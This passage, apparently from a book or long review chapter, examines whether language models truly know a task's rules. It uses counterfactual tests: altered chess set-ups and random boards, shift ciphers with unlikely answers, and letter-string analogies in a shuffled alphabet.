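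*Go-Go-Go* (2026), a paper about a variant of Go, attributes the huge number of chess variants partly to the detail of the rules, which cover six kinds of piece, the starting set-up and special moves such as castling. Three alterations matter here because they have different implications for a model's competence.

Researchers can change the starting set-up, the positions or the rules of chess. Wu and colleagues swapped the knights and bishops in the starting set-up but kept the rules of movement. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, kept every rule but placed pieces on the board at random, which gave the model positions unlike those in ordinary games. Changes to the rules can affect either how the pieces move or what counts as winning. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language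 Models* (2025) uses a game in which models must infer changed rules of movement, such as a piece having to move exactly two squares diagonally. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested new set-ups, unfamiliar positions and a changed way of winning, but on a model trained only on chess.

A person who gets confused when the pieces move in new ways is having trouble with a different game, but an odd-looking position in ordinary chess follows the usual rules, so someone who makes illegal moves because of it is having trouble with chess itself.

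### Swapped knights and bishops

Wu and colleagues asked their four models whether short chess openings were legal. In one example, White and Black each advance a pawn and then move a bishop along the diagonal that the pawn has opened. This is legal in ordinary chess. If the knights and bishops swap starting squares, the same opening is illegal, because the pieces making those diagonal moves are now knights, which can only move in an L shape.

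The researchers generated 400 openings, 200 legal only with the ordinary set-up and 200 legal only with the swapped one. A model that guessed, or that always gave the same answer, would be right about half the time.

When asked to work in steps, GPT-4 judged 87.8 per cent of the openings correctly with the ordinary set-up and 53.6 per cent with the swapped one. Without that request, it scored 73.8 and 50.0 per cent. Guessing on 400 such questions gives a score between 45 and 55 per cent about nineteen times in twenty, so neither result on the swapped set-up is clearly better than chance. The other three models scored between 48.0 and 60.2 per cent even on ordinary chess, so they showed little competence that the swap could reduce.

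In the comprehension check, GPT-4 named the right starting squares for the knights and bishops in all 120 of its answers, so it understood which pieces had moved. But it may not have kept the swap in mind while judging the openings, and its scores don't show whether it did.

The reason is chess notation. With the pieces swapped, the example reads 1. e4 e6 2. Nfe2 Nc5, where N stands for a knight and Nfe2 moves the knight on the f-file (the sixth column) to e2. An ordinary board has no knight on the f-file at the start, and neither black knight can reach c5 in one move. A model that used the ordinary board would call this opening illegal, which happens to be correct. If most of the rewritten openings look illegal on an ordinary board, a model that ignored the swap would answer "no" nearly every time and score about 50 per cent. But in the base-9 test, a model that ignored the change would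 have scored 0, so the mistake was much easier to detect.

So GPT-4 may have lost track of where the pieces stood, or kept track but misapplied the rules of movement. Misapplying the rules would cast more doubt on its success with the ordinary set-up. Losing track would be closer to what Gemma did when it gave base-10 answers to base-8 sums.

The swapped set-up doesn't seem to be harder in itself. It is one of the 960 in Chess960, a variant that Bobby Fischer proposed in 1996 to stop players from relying on memorised openings. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, compared all 960 using Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any person. He estimated how hard it is to pick out the best moves in the first part of the game, and the ordinary set-up came out close to average. That result doesn't show how hard the swapped set-up is, and it concerns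 finding good moves rather than legal ones. Still, the pieces move as they always do, so it is hard to see why their legal moves should be much harder to judge from different squares.

### Random boards under the ordinary rules

Pleiss and colleagues changed neither the rules nor the pieces. They built three sets of 500 positions that differ in how likely they, or similar positions, are to have appeared in a model's training data.

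The familiar positions come from well-known openings, and each had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the near-familiar positions, the researchers played ten random legal moves for each side from the usual starting position and discarded any result in the database. For the random boards, they put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. They discarded boards that were impossible or on which the game was already over.

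Each model received a position as text and had to name the best move in a fixed format and give a short reason. The prompt included a warning that an illegal move would count as a failure.

Pleiss and colleagues counted illegal moves and measured move quality by centipawn loss, which is how much a move worsens the player's position in Stockfish's estimate, in hundredths of a pawn. A loss under 10 means the move was about as good as Stockfish's own choice, and a loss far above 100 means a blunder. They capped the loss at 1,000 and assigned that value to every illegal move.

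Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash ran at their lowest reasoning settings. OpenAI's GPT-5 ran at both minimal and moderate settings. The GPT-5 figures below come from a second scoring of the same answers, which identified each move by its start and end squares.

| Model | Illegal moves (%): familiar | Near-familiar | Random | Average loss: familiar | Near-familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
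| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 9 | 70 | 287 |

Every model did worse on near-familiar positions than on familiar ones, and worse still on random ones, except that GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves only on the random boards. At the low settings, all three models made illegal moves on more than half of the random boards. Even when Pleiss and colleagues excluded illegal moves, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning played no better on random boards than a program that picks legal moves at random. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures don't show what the best current models can do.

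### Why legality is the cleaner test

A fall in move quality is hard to interpret, because a good move may be harder to find on a strange board. People would probably play worse there too, since much of a strong player's skill lies in recognising familiar arrangements of pieces. For comparison, Pleiss and colleagues ran Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess program. Its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns depending on the kind of position, which suggests that the three sets differ in difficulty, or at least in how much a mistake worsens the position.

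Whether a chess move is legal doesn't depend on judgment. To check a move, a player has to know where the pieces stand, how the piece being moved can move, and whether the move leaves the player's own king under attack. Pleiss and colleagues argue that an agent who has learned these rules should become slower on a strange board but not break the rules more often.

No human players tried the same positions, so the results can't show that people meet this standard. The best evidence offered is a study by Reingold and Sheridan (2023), in which experts and novices had to spot a certain kind of attack on the king. An unfamiliar notation slowed both groups, but their error rates stayed below 1 per cent. This supports the argument only a little, because the task was much simpler than choosing a move on a full board and only the notation was unfamiliar.

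The count of illegal moves is also imperfect, because it includes badly formed answers. This matters mainly for Claude, which often wrote out its thoughts before giving a move, against its instructions. On 200 of the 500 random boards, it reached the length limit before finishing its answer. Of the 300 answers it completed, 54.3 per cent were illegal, compared with 72.0 per cent of all 500. The 300 boards may not be typical, but the completed answers are better evidence of Claude's grasp of the rules because they exclude failures caused by the length limit.

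Check is a more serious complication. A player whose king is under attack is in check and must deal with the attack at once, which rules out most otherwise legal moves. Because Pleiss and colleagues scattered the pieces at random, the player to move was in check on 270 of the 500 random boards, compared with only 2 of the familiar positions. A model that handles check poorly could therefore do very well on familiar positions and badly on random boards, even if familiarity made no difference.

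Check explains much of the result, since 57 to 97 per cent of the illegal moves on random boards, depending on the model, came when the player was in check. On one such board, with White in check, GPT-3.5 tried to promote a pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tried to capture a piece with its knight, both ignoring the attack on the king. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning noticed the check and found a legal reply, but the move gave up a winning position, so legality and move quality need separate treatment.

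Familiarity also seems to matter. Even if we leave out positions with a check, all the models made more illegal moves on random boards than on near-familiar ones. GPT-4o's rate, for example, rose from 32.7 to 51.7 per cent.

Pleiss and colleagues report an association between familiarity and performance, but don't claim to have isolated its cause. They couldn't inspect the models' training data, so they had to estimate which positions were familiar. The random boards also differ in ways other than familiarity. Each side has pieces worth about 25 points on average, compared with about 39 in the familiar positions, and there are fewer legal moves.

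The way the positions were written may also have affected the results. The models received each position as a line of letters and digits listing what stands on each row of the board. Software splits text into tokens, which are often parts of words, before a model processes it, and the line for a common opening may split into more familiar tokens than the line for a random board. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that this could make random boards harder to read, but reply that a model with a robust ability should be able to read the characters one by one instead. In Sosa's terms, though, difficulty reading the board is more like poor light than like ignorance of the rules. They didn't try presenting the positions another way, so their results don't settle whether the format mattered.

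### What more reasoning changed

GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens per familiar position at the moderate setting and about 17,000 per random board, which Pleiss and colleagues put at roughly 51 pages of text for one move. It still broke the rules on more than 10 per cent of the random boards. Pleiss and colleagues find this significant because checking a move takes a limited number of steps, so extra time ought to be enough.

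They calculate that each additional 1,000 tokens improved play by 22.5 per cent in familiar positions but only 3.8 per cent on random boards. They suggest that reasoning mainly helps current models retrieve what they have already learned.

The illegal moves don't fit this suggestion very well. On random boards, more reasoning cut GPT-5's rate of illegal moves from 65.0 to 12.4 per cent, though it could not have stored answers to those boards. With moderate reasoning, it made an illegal move on only 0.9 per cent of the random boards where the player was not in check. GPT-5 seems to have learned how the pieces move on any board, but it needs reasoning to apply the rules and sometimes misses an attack on its own king.

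If the reasoning budget is part of a model's shape, the minimal setting kept GPT-5 from using a competence it already had. Fifty pages of reasoning for a single move is a lot of help, but the model wrote them itself, and the only information it received about the position was where the pieces stood. It therefore deserves more credit for its legal moves than GPT-4 did for base-9 sums that followed sixteen worked examples.

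### A model that learned only chess

Mészáros and colleagues trained a model with 270 million weights on about 528 million positions, each paired with the move Stockfish ranked best. The model is a transformer, the same broad type of network as a language model, but it takes only chess positions as input and outputs only moves. Its design allowed it to output illegal moves.

Before training, the researchers removed every position that a player could reach only by promoting a pawn, such as a board with three white queens. They then tested the model on boards of the kind they had removed. It made legal moves on 100 per cent of ordinary test positions, 97.2 per cent of boards with too many pieces of one kind, and 96.5 per cent of Chess960 starting positions. On extreme boards, with up to fifteen white knights, it moved legally 90.2 per cent of the time but chose the move Stockfish ranked best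 on only 2 per cent of them.

These results are evidence against the idea that a network trained on examples can follow the rules only in positions like those examples. They don't show that a language model can follow the rules in unfamiliar positions, because the chess model was trained on far more positions than a language model is likely to get in a form it can learn from as easily. The extreme boards also aren't directly comparable with the random boards that Pleiss and colleagues used, because Black has only a king on the extreme boards, so White is never in check. On a separate set of unfamiliar puzzles, the chess model made only four illegal moves in 1,000. All four exposed its own king to attack, breaking the same part of the rules that the language models had so much trouble with.

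The model also played full games of ordinary chess, Chess960 and Horde. In Horde, White starts with 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing all of them instead of by checkmate. Mészáros and colleagues ran a tournament in each game against five weakened versions of a chess program, and also let the model play people and other programs on the website Lichess.

| Game | Legal moves (%) | Place among six players | Rating on Lichess |
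|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 99.92 | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.36 | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 95.96 | 6th | 1178 |

In Chess960, the model fell from third place to fifth in the tournament, but its rating on Lichess hardly changed. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that this has to do with the opponents, though this is only a conjecture because they couldn't choose who played the model online. A chess program searches in the same way from any starting position, whereas people rely partly on remembered openings and also play worse when the pieces are shuffled. If they are right, a rating against people would understate how much worse the model plays in unfamiliar positions, because its opponents play worse too.

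Horde shows that a model can follow the rules and still play badly. The model's moves were nearly always legal, yet it finished last, with a rating better than only 8.4 per cent of players. It won 45 of 250 games as Black, which has a new way of winning, and 31 of 250 as White, which has the usual aim and a mass of pawns. Capturing pieces is generally useful in ordinary chess, so a habit learned there may have helped the model as Black even if it had not adapted to the new aim.

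Wu and colleagues report a comparable result for language models in SET, a card game in which three cards form a set if, for each feature, they are all alike or all different. GPT-4 saw two cards and had to find the third. When the researchers changed the rule for one feature, so that exactly two of the three cards had to match, its accuracy fell from 100 to 61 per cent when they asked it for steps, and to 21 per cent when they did not. Part of this fall may be because the changed task is harder. Under the usual rule, two cards determine the third, but under the changed rule two cards would fit, and the player must check which of them is on the table.

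Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, is more sceptical about models trained on chess. He trained very small models, with 25 million weights, and tested them on puzzles that end in checkmate within three moves. A model trained on 13.3 million other puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5 per cent of the time, while one trained on positions from full games between chess programs did so only 28.3 per cent of the time. Tang concludes that the kind of position in the training data largely determines whether such a model can make legal moves. But the second model was trained on fewer than 55,000 positions, about 1/244 as many as the first. It may have failed because it had too few examples of any kind, which would also explain why Mészáros and colleagues' model did so much better.

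### Tests of stronger models

Several later tests of language models use ordinary chess. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 solved 96 per cent of checkmate-in-one puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro solved 84 per cent. Both solved 68 per cent of puzzles that require a defensive move. These scores are good, but they measure the models' strength in ordinary positions, and a model could reach them whether or not it had learned rules that also hold on a random board.

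*Game Arena* (2026) has models play whole games without a list of legal moves, and a model that keeps making illegal moves loses. It also has a mode with a wider range of openings, to reduce reliance on a few familiar ones. This is useful, but the games are still ordinary chess, and varying the openings changes the task much less than scattering the pieces does.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) comes closer to testing the rules themselves. It gave models 500 positions that break the rules of chess and told them to check each position before evaluating it. The weakest model rejected only 44.2 per cent of the positions, even though most broke more than one rule and so gave it several chances to notice a problem. The strongest rejected 96.0 per cent, so a general verdict on language models would hide a large difference between them.

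### Recalling a move and applying the rules

A model can make a legal move in a familiar position by applying the rules or by recalling what players usually do there. Each familiar position in the test had occurred at least 1,000 times in strong players' games, so the usual replies were very probably in the training data too. Those replies are legal, so a model that repeats one makes a legal move without applying any rule. Similarly, a singer who has memorised an aria in a language she doesn't speak will produce grammatical sentences. Her performance shows memory and singing ability, but not knowledge of the language's grammar.

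Recall of whole positions can't be the full explanation, even at the low reasoning settings. Gemini moved legally on 91.8 per cent of the near-familiar boards and Claude on 83.0 per cent, though none of those boards was in the database. Both models must have had some way of finding legal moves in new positions. It may have been a partial grasp of the rules, or habits about where each piece tends to go, which would work less well as the boards became stranger.

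The random boards test this more directly than base 9 tests addition. Base-9 addition is arguably a partly separate skill with its own addition table, whereas a random board keeps the same pieces, rules and instructions. Check comes up more often there, but dealing with check is part of ordinary chess. If a model moves legally in well-known openings but breaks the rules elsewhere, the narrow attribution would credit it with making legal moves in positions that people often reach. That may accurately describe what the model can do, but it falls short of knowing the rules of chess, which apply to rare positions too.

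## Ciphers and other tasks with improbable answers

The random chess boards kept the rules but changed the positions. An experimenter using a simple cipher can keep even more of the task the same and change only how likely the correct answer is as ordinary text.

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. The reader decodes the message by counting back the same number of places. With a shift of 3, FDW stands for CAT. The procedure works equally well on nonsense, so FDX stands for CAU. If someone could decode FDW but not FDX, we would wonder whether they had really got CAT by counting back.

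### Three kinds of probability

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would be somewhat like this person. Learning to predict text teaches a model which words and sentences are common, and they expected this to affect the model's answers even in tasks where the correct answer doesn't depend on how common the words or sentences are.

"Embers of Autoregression" (McCoy et al., 2023) distinguishes three probabilities. Task probability is how often a kind of task appears in text. Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as ordinary text, and input probability is the same measure for the text the model receives. McCoy et al. expected input probability to matter least, since models can often handle inputs they have never seen, whereas output probability can affect which answer a model gives whenever it is unsure.

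Their argument about output probability uses Bayes' rule, which in this case says that

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right-hand side measures how well an answer fits the code, and the second measures how likely that answer is as text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every sentence except the correct one, so the second makes no difference. But models rarely decode perfectly, so several candidates fit to some degree, and the second factor favours the one that is most likely as text.

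McCoy and colleagues expect a model to behave much as if it calculated these factors separately, but they don't assume that it does. They claim only that some tasks and answers are harder for models than others, not that models can't manage the harder ones.

### Rare shifts

To test the effect of task probability, the researchers asked GPT-4 to decode 100 sentences from a news service at every shift from 1 to 25. Each prompt stated the shift and included a decoded example. GPT-4 got 82 per cent of the sentences right at a shift of 1, 76 per cent at 3 and about half at 13. It scored below 3 per cent at all the remaining shifts, including 2.

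Those three shifts are also the most common in a large sample of web text. A shift of 1 is the easiest to explain, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. In that sample, a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common as a shift of 12. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao et al., 2024), the published version of the study, compared the two shifts in more models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 all decoded messages significantly better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, while Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 scored close to zero on both. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, so it may have had a more general method.

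A shift of 12 is no harder than a shift of 13 and involves slightly less counting. Because 13 is half of 26, a shift of 13 has the small advantage that one table of letters works for both encoding and decoding. But GPT-4 did even better on shifts of 1 and 3, which don't have that advantage.

As with base 8 and base 9, a model could know the substitution table for a shift of 13 without knowing the one for a shift of 12. Failing at 12 would then be a reason to credit it with decoding only at certain shifts, but no reason to doubt that it was decoding when it succeeded at 13.

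Other pairs of tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order, but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which is much rarer in text. It sorted 82 per cent of number lists correctly into ascending order and 80 per cent into descending order, both of which are common.

GPT-4 also did better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. The first calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and GPT-4 did it more accurately when the prompt mentioned this. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the mention of temperature may have helped GPT-4 either to use a general ability it already had or to recall particular pairs of temperatures. They tried to make recall less likely by using only numbers above 500 that are not multiples of 10, which excluded 99.8 per cent of the conversions in a sample of web text.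 But an opening sentence that did not mention temperature also raised accuracy, which neither explanation predicts.

### Unlikely answers

To test the effect of output probability, McCoy and colleagues kept the shift at 13 and changed only the sentences. They started with the 100 news sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They then replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Finally, they shuffled all but the first and last words of these altered sentences, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The last two sentences contain the same words, so decoding them letter by letter takes the same work.

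GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the likely sentences and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. Reversing the order of a list of words does not require understanding the sentence that results, but GPT-4 got 97 per cent right when that sentence was likely and 53 per cent when it was unlikely.

Another comparison uses the same sentences for encoding and decoding. The two are the same operation at a shift of 13, so a model that can turn "fgnl" into "stay" should also be able to turn "stay" into "fgnl". GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of the likely sentences but encoded only 21 per cent. The main difference is that decoding produces English and encoding produces what looks like gibberish.

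Input probability had a weaker effect, as the researchers expected. GPT-4's accuracy at encoding fell from 21 per cent for likely sentences to 11 per cent for unlikely ones, and in several other tasks it didn't fall significantly. The exception was recalling birthdays, where the answer can't be worked out from the question. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99 per cent of the most frequently mentioned public figures in the test, but for only 23 per cent of the least mentioned.

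GPT-4's mistakes are more informative than its scores. McCoy and colleagues took likely sentences and replaced one word in each with a similar but implausible one. In a sentence about people building a bridge "of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead. Across these sentences, it produced the original wording more often than the altered wording, which was the correct answer. The researchers suspect that people would make some of the same corrections, but they didn't test human participants.

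At a shift of 13, GPT-4's answers differed from the correct ones by an average of 3.4 single-letter changes. At a shift of 10, the average was 68.4, and some answers had nothing to do with the message, including one that was the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. GPT-4 was clearly decoding at a shift of 13, even when it made mistakes, but was hardly decoding at all at a shift of 10.

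The gap between 51 and 13 per cent also overstates the difference in decoding, because a sentence with even one wrong word was scored as wrong. If every sentence had ten words and GPT-4 had the same independent chance of getting each one right, it would need to get about 94 per cent of words right to score 51 per cent on sentences, and about 82 per cent to score 13 per cent. These assumptions are crude, but a model that decodes four words in five still has considerable skill at the task.

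GPT-4 was much worse at judging its own reliability. The researchers collected fifteen of its wrong answers on counting, rearranging words and decoding at a shift of 10. After each one, they asked it to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 10, and it answered 1 every time. Unlike Sosa's hunter, who knows when to pass up a poor shot, GPT-4 apparently couldn't recognise a question it was likely to get wrong, even after it had answered incorrectly.

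### A worked example

Suppose a model has narrowed a coded word down to two candidates, and the coded letters favour the right one by 100 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply these odds by the candidates' odds as ordinary text. If the right answer is ten times likelier than the other candidate as ordinary text, the combined odds are 1,000 to 1, which gives it a probability of 99.9 per cent. If it is a thousand times less likely, the combined odds are 1 to 10, and its probability is only about 9 per cent.

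Suppose a second model can't decode, so its choice depends only on how likely the text is. The table shows the percentage of the time each model would pick the right answer if it chose according to these odds.

| The right answer as text, compared with its rival | Model with decoding evidence | Model without decoding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times likelier | 99.9 | 90.9 |
| 10 times less likely | 90.9 | 9.1 |
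| 1,000 times less likely | 9.1 | 0.1 |

In the first row, the two models are hard to tell apart. The one that can't decode would get all of twenty such words right about 15 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0, which McCoy and colleagues used, both models would always choose the more likely candidate and score 100 per cent, though only one would be decoding. The other would be guessing from what is likely in English, so its correct answers would not count as decoding.

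The last row shows why a model that fails on unlikely text may still be able to decode. The first model's decoding evidence is as strong there as before, and still raises its chance of success from 0.1 to 9 per cent. The model usually fails because its very strong bias towards ordinary text outweighs that evidence. The bias comes from the model's own weights, so it is more like a habit that competes with a skill, as when a driver takes her usual exit by mistake, than an outside condition like ice on the road.

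To tell the two models apart, an experimenter should therefore use answers that are only moderately unlikely, as in the middle row, because very unlikely answers can make both models fail nearly every time. At a temperature of 0, both would score zero in the last row.

The example has only two candidates, though, while a coded sentence could stand for a vast number of others. Without decoding evidence, a model would almost never guess the right sentence, even an ordinary one. It would be more likely to produce something famous, as GPT-4 did at a shift of 10. GPT-4's 51 per cent at a shift of 13 therefore can't have come from guessing alone. The example fits single words better, when the rest of the sentence leaves only a few possibilities.

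Researchers can measure a model's expectations when it has no decoding evidence. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters favour no particular shift, so an unbiased model would give each of the 26 options, including a shift of 0, a probability of about 4 per cent. All three models had clear favourites. The larger of two Gemma models strongly preferred a single shift, a preference that Cheng and colleagues think may reflect Caesar's use of 3. These expectations concern the task rather than sentences, but they show that a model can have a definite preference when nothing in the input supports one.

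### Correct words after wrong steps

Final answers alone can't show how much of a model's success came from decoding and how much from expecting a likely word. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 write out each decoded letter before giving the whole word. The seven-letter strings ranged from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70 per cent of the most likely strings and 26 per cent of the least likely.

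They also checked whether the letters GPT-4 wrote down were correct. The table gives the results for 100 strings of each kind.

| Shift and type of string | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, likely | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13, unlikely | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |
| 4, likely | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
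| 4, unlikely | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |

At a shift of 13, GPT-4 wrote all the letters correctly for 16 of the likely strings and 16 of the unlikely ones, so by this measure it decoded both equally well. The difference arose when it combined the letters into an answer. For example, if it had written S, T, A, Z, it might answer "stay", which would correct an error if the word was "stay" but introduce one if it was "staz".

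So 55 of the 70 correct answers for likely strings followed at least one wrong letter. This is a little like the shot with the two gusts, where one error cancels another, except that the second gust was a coincidence, whereas GPT-4 corrected its letters fairly reliably when the answer was a common word. Recovering ordinary words from faulty letters therefore seems to be a skill, like a proofreader's ability to restore a misprinted word. It is useful, since people rarely encode nonsense, but narrower than the ability to decode any string.

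GPT-4 made more of these successful corrections at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at 13, the common shift, it could also recall the answer directly from the coded word. Across all shifts, though, the final answers GPT-4 put together were generally less accurate than the letters it had written.

Other results suggest that GPT-4 had partly learned the general procedure. When it wrote out its steps, its accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, then recovered as the shift approached 25. A decoder that sometimes makes mistakes while counting would show this pattern if it could count in both directions, since going back 25 letters is the same as going forward one. Memorised answers wouldn't produce this pattern, because large shifts such as 25 are rare. However, accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which needs the most counting, presumably because of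 memorisation.

GPT-4 was also nearly perfect at an equivalent task that used numbers in place of letters. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that it had the core reasoning ability needed for shift ciphers. The number task doesn't require knowing the order of the alphabet, so gaps in that knowledge could explain some of GPT-4's failures with letters. They can't explain all of them, because GPT-4 still made mistakes with letters when the researchers supplied each letter's position and asked it to do the arithmetic.

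### o1-preview and later tests

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested the model on some of the same tasks. Its decoding accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely. Output probability still had a large effect, but o1-preview did almost as well on unlikely sentences as GPT-4 had on likely ones.

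The gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared with o1-preview. When the coded sentences were likely, it did about equally well at shifts of 12 and 13. It was also almost perfect at forming a word from the second letters of a list of words, a task that is much rarer than using the first letters and had been very hard for earlier models. McCoy and colleagues wondered whether these tests had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with the same letter, o1-preview was better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the coded sentences were unlikely, it did better at a shift of 13 than at 12.

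Even where accuracy was nearly equal, o1-preview sometimes used far more tokens on the rare version of a task. The extra time doesn't count against its competence, just as it wouldn't for a person adding in base 9. These results therefore support attributing a broader competence to o1-preview than to GPT-4, one that covers shift ciphers in general, although it was less reliable on unlikely text.

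The researchers offer two explanations for why output probability still mattered. The model may favour likely text as it writes each step of its reasoning, as GPT-4 did. It may also work through several lines of reasoning and tend to select one that leads to a plausible answer. In that case, extra reasoning might not remove the bias toward ordinary text and could even strengthen it.

In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) found a similar effect when they tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words. At a shift of 3, it decoded all of the English texts but only 28 per cent of the nonsense texts. The figures were 80 and 40 per cent at a shift of 6, and 68 and 32 per cent at a shift of 9. Most of the other models they tested scored zero on nearly everything.

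Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised how some English words look when enciphered. That is plausible for a shift of 3, but less so for shifts of 6 and 9, which are much rarer. If the model expected ordinary text, that would explain the gap at all three shifts without any memorised words.

They also had GPT-4o write out a table matching each letter to its coded form before it answered. The tables were correct, but at a shift of 6 GPT-4o still got only 10 per cent of the English texts right across encoding and decoding. So a missing table, which may explain GPT-4's failures in base 9, can't explain these errors.

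None of these experiments tested the strongest models of 2026. Models that can run code have an easier way to do these tasks, because a short program decodes likely and unlikely sentences equally well. McCoy and colleagues noticed that a version of GPT-4 with this ability did much better on their tasks. The model deserves credit for writing a correct program, even though the program does the counting.

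Newer tests don't always vary how likely the answer is. *SubTokenTest* (2026), a set of tasks that require models to work with individual letters, includes shift ciphers. In its sample decoding task, the answer begins "Education is the key to unlocking a world of opportunities". A model that decoded only "Education is the k" could probably guess much of the rest.

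## Letter-string puzzles in a shuffled alphabet

A short program can decode a shift cipher because the whole task is counting through the alphabet. Letter-string puzzles also depend on the order of the alphabet, but the solver first has to work out the rule. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter of the first string moved one place forward in the alphabet.

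The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles as a simple setting for studying how people make analogies. They have no single correct answer. Someone who answers i j k e follows another rule that fits the example, "replace the last letter with e". The researchers discussed here counted only one answer as correct, usually the one that most people prefer.

Now suppose the puzzle comes with a new alphabet. Its first 13 letters, in order, are x y l k w b f z t n j r q, and the remaining 13 are a h v g m u o p d i c s e.

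If b f z t becomes b f z n, what does p d i c become? In this alphabet n comes straight after t, so the rule is the same as before: replace the last letter with the one that follows it. The letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s. A person can solve this by looking back at the list a couple of times, and knowing the ordinary alphabet doesn't help.

### GPT-3's success and the first challenges

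In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave letter-string puzzles in the ordinary alphabet to OpenAI's GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. The puzzles used six kinds of change: extending a sequence, moving the last letter forward, moving the first letter back, removing a repeated letter, fixing a letter that breaks the sequence, and sorting. Harder puzzles required applying the change to something less similar, such as a reversed string or the words "cold cool warm". GPT-3 did better than the students on average, and both did worse as the puzzles got harder. Webb et al. concluded that GPT-3 had acquired the ability to reason by analogy without direct training on such problems.

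In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) tested GPT-3 on puzzles that used the shuffled alphabet above and steps of two letters instead of one. Its accuracy fell below 10 per cent on four of the six kinds of puzzle. It held up only on removing a repeated letter and on sorting, where the answer uses only letters already in the string. A group of 121 students did about as well on the new puzzles as on the ordinary ones, although the original study's first author, when shown the new puzzles, had expected people to find them much harder too.

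Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and used only the simplest puzzles. Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, their 136 human participants averaged 75 per cent correct, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-3, 45 for GPT-4 and 35 for GPT-3.5. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse when the letters were shuffled and worse still with symbols.

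In the comprehension check, GPT-4 named the letter before or after a given one almost perfectly, so it could follow the new order at least one step at a time. Lewis and Mitchell examined a sample of wrong answers. About 39 per cent of people's errors followed a different rule that also fitted the example, compared with 22 per cent of GPT-4's and 6 per cent of GPT-3's. The models sometimes went back to the ordinary alphabet, much as Gemma gave base-10 answers to base-8 sums.

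People saw a solved example before they began, but a similar prompt did not help the models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), a fuller study, reports that a prompt modelled on the human instructions, including a solved example, gave worse results than the one the study used. On puzzles one level harder, people in that study got only 36 per cent right and GPT-4 got 27 per cent, and people did substantially worse when those puzzles used symbols.

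### The counting explanation

Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled alphabet, besides making the puzzle unfamiliar, requires the solver to count to find the positions of letters in a list, and that language models were known to count badly. On this view, GPT-4 failed because it lacked a helper skill, one the task requires but isn't meant to test.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. They didn't tell it to use code or mention that positions mattered. It did about as well as the 196 people they tested, although neither was close to perfect. The paper's count of errors implies that GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 puzzles, or 58 per cent, divided as follows:

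| Kind of puzzle | Solved, out of 20 | Wrong answers that followed another valid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Move the last letter forward | 19 | 0 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 18 | 1 |
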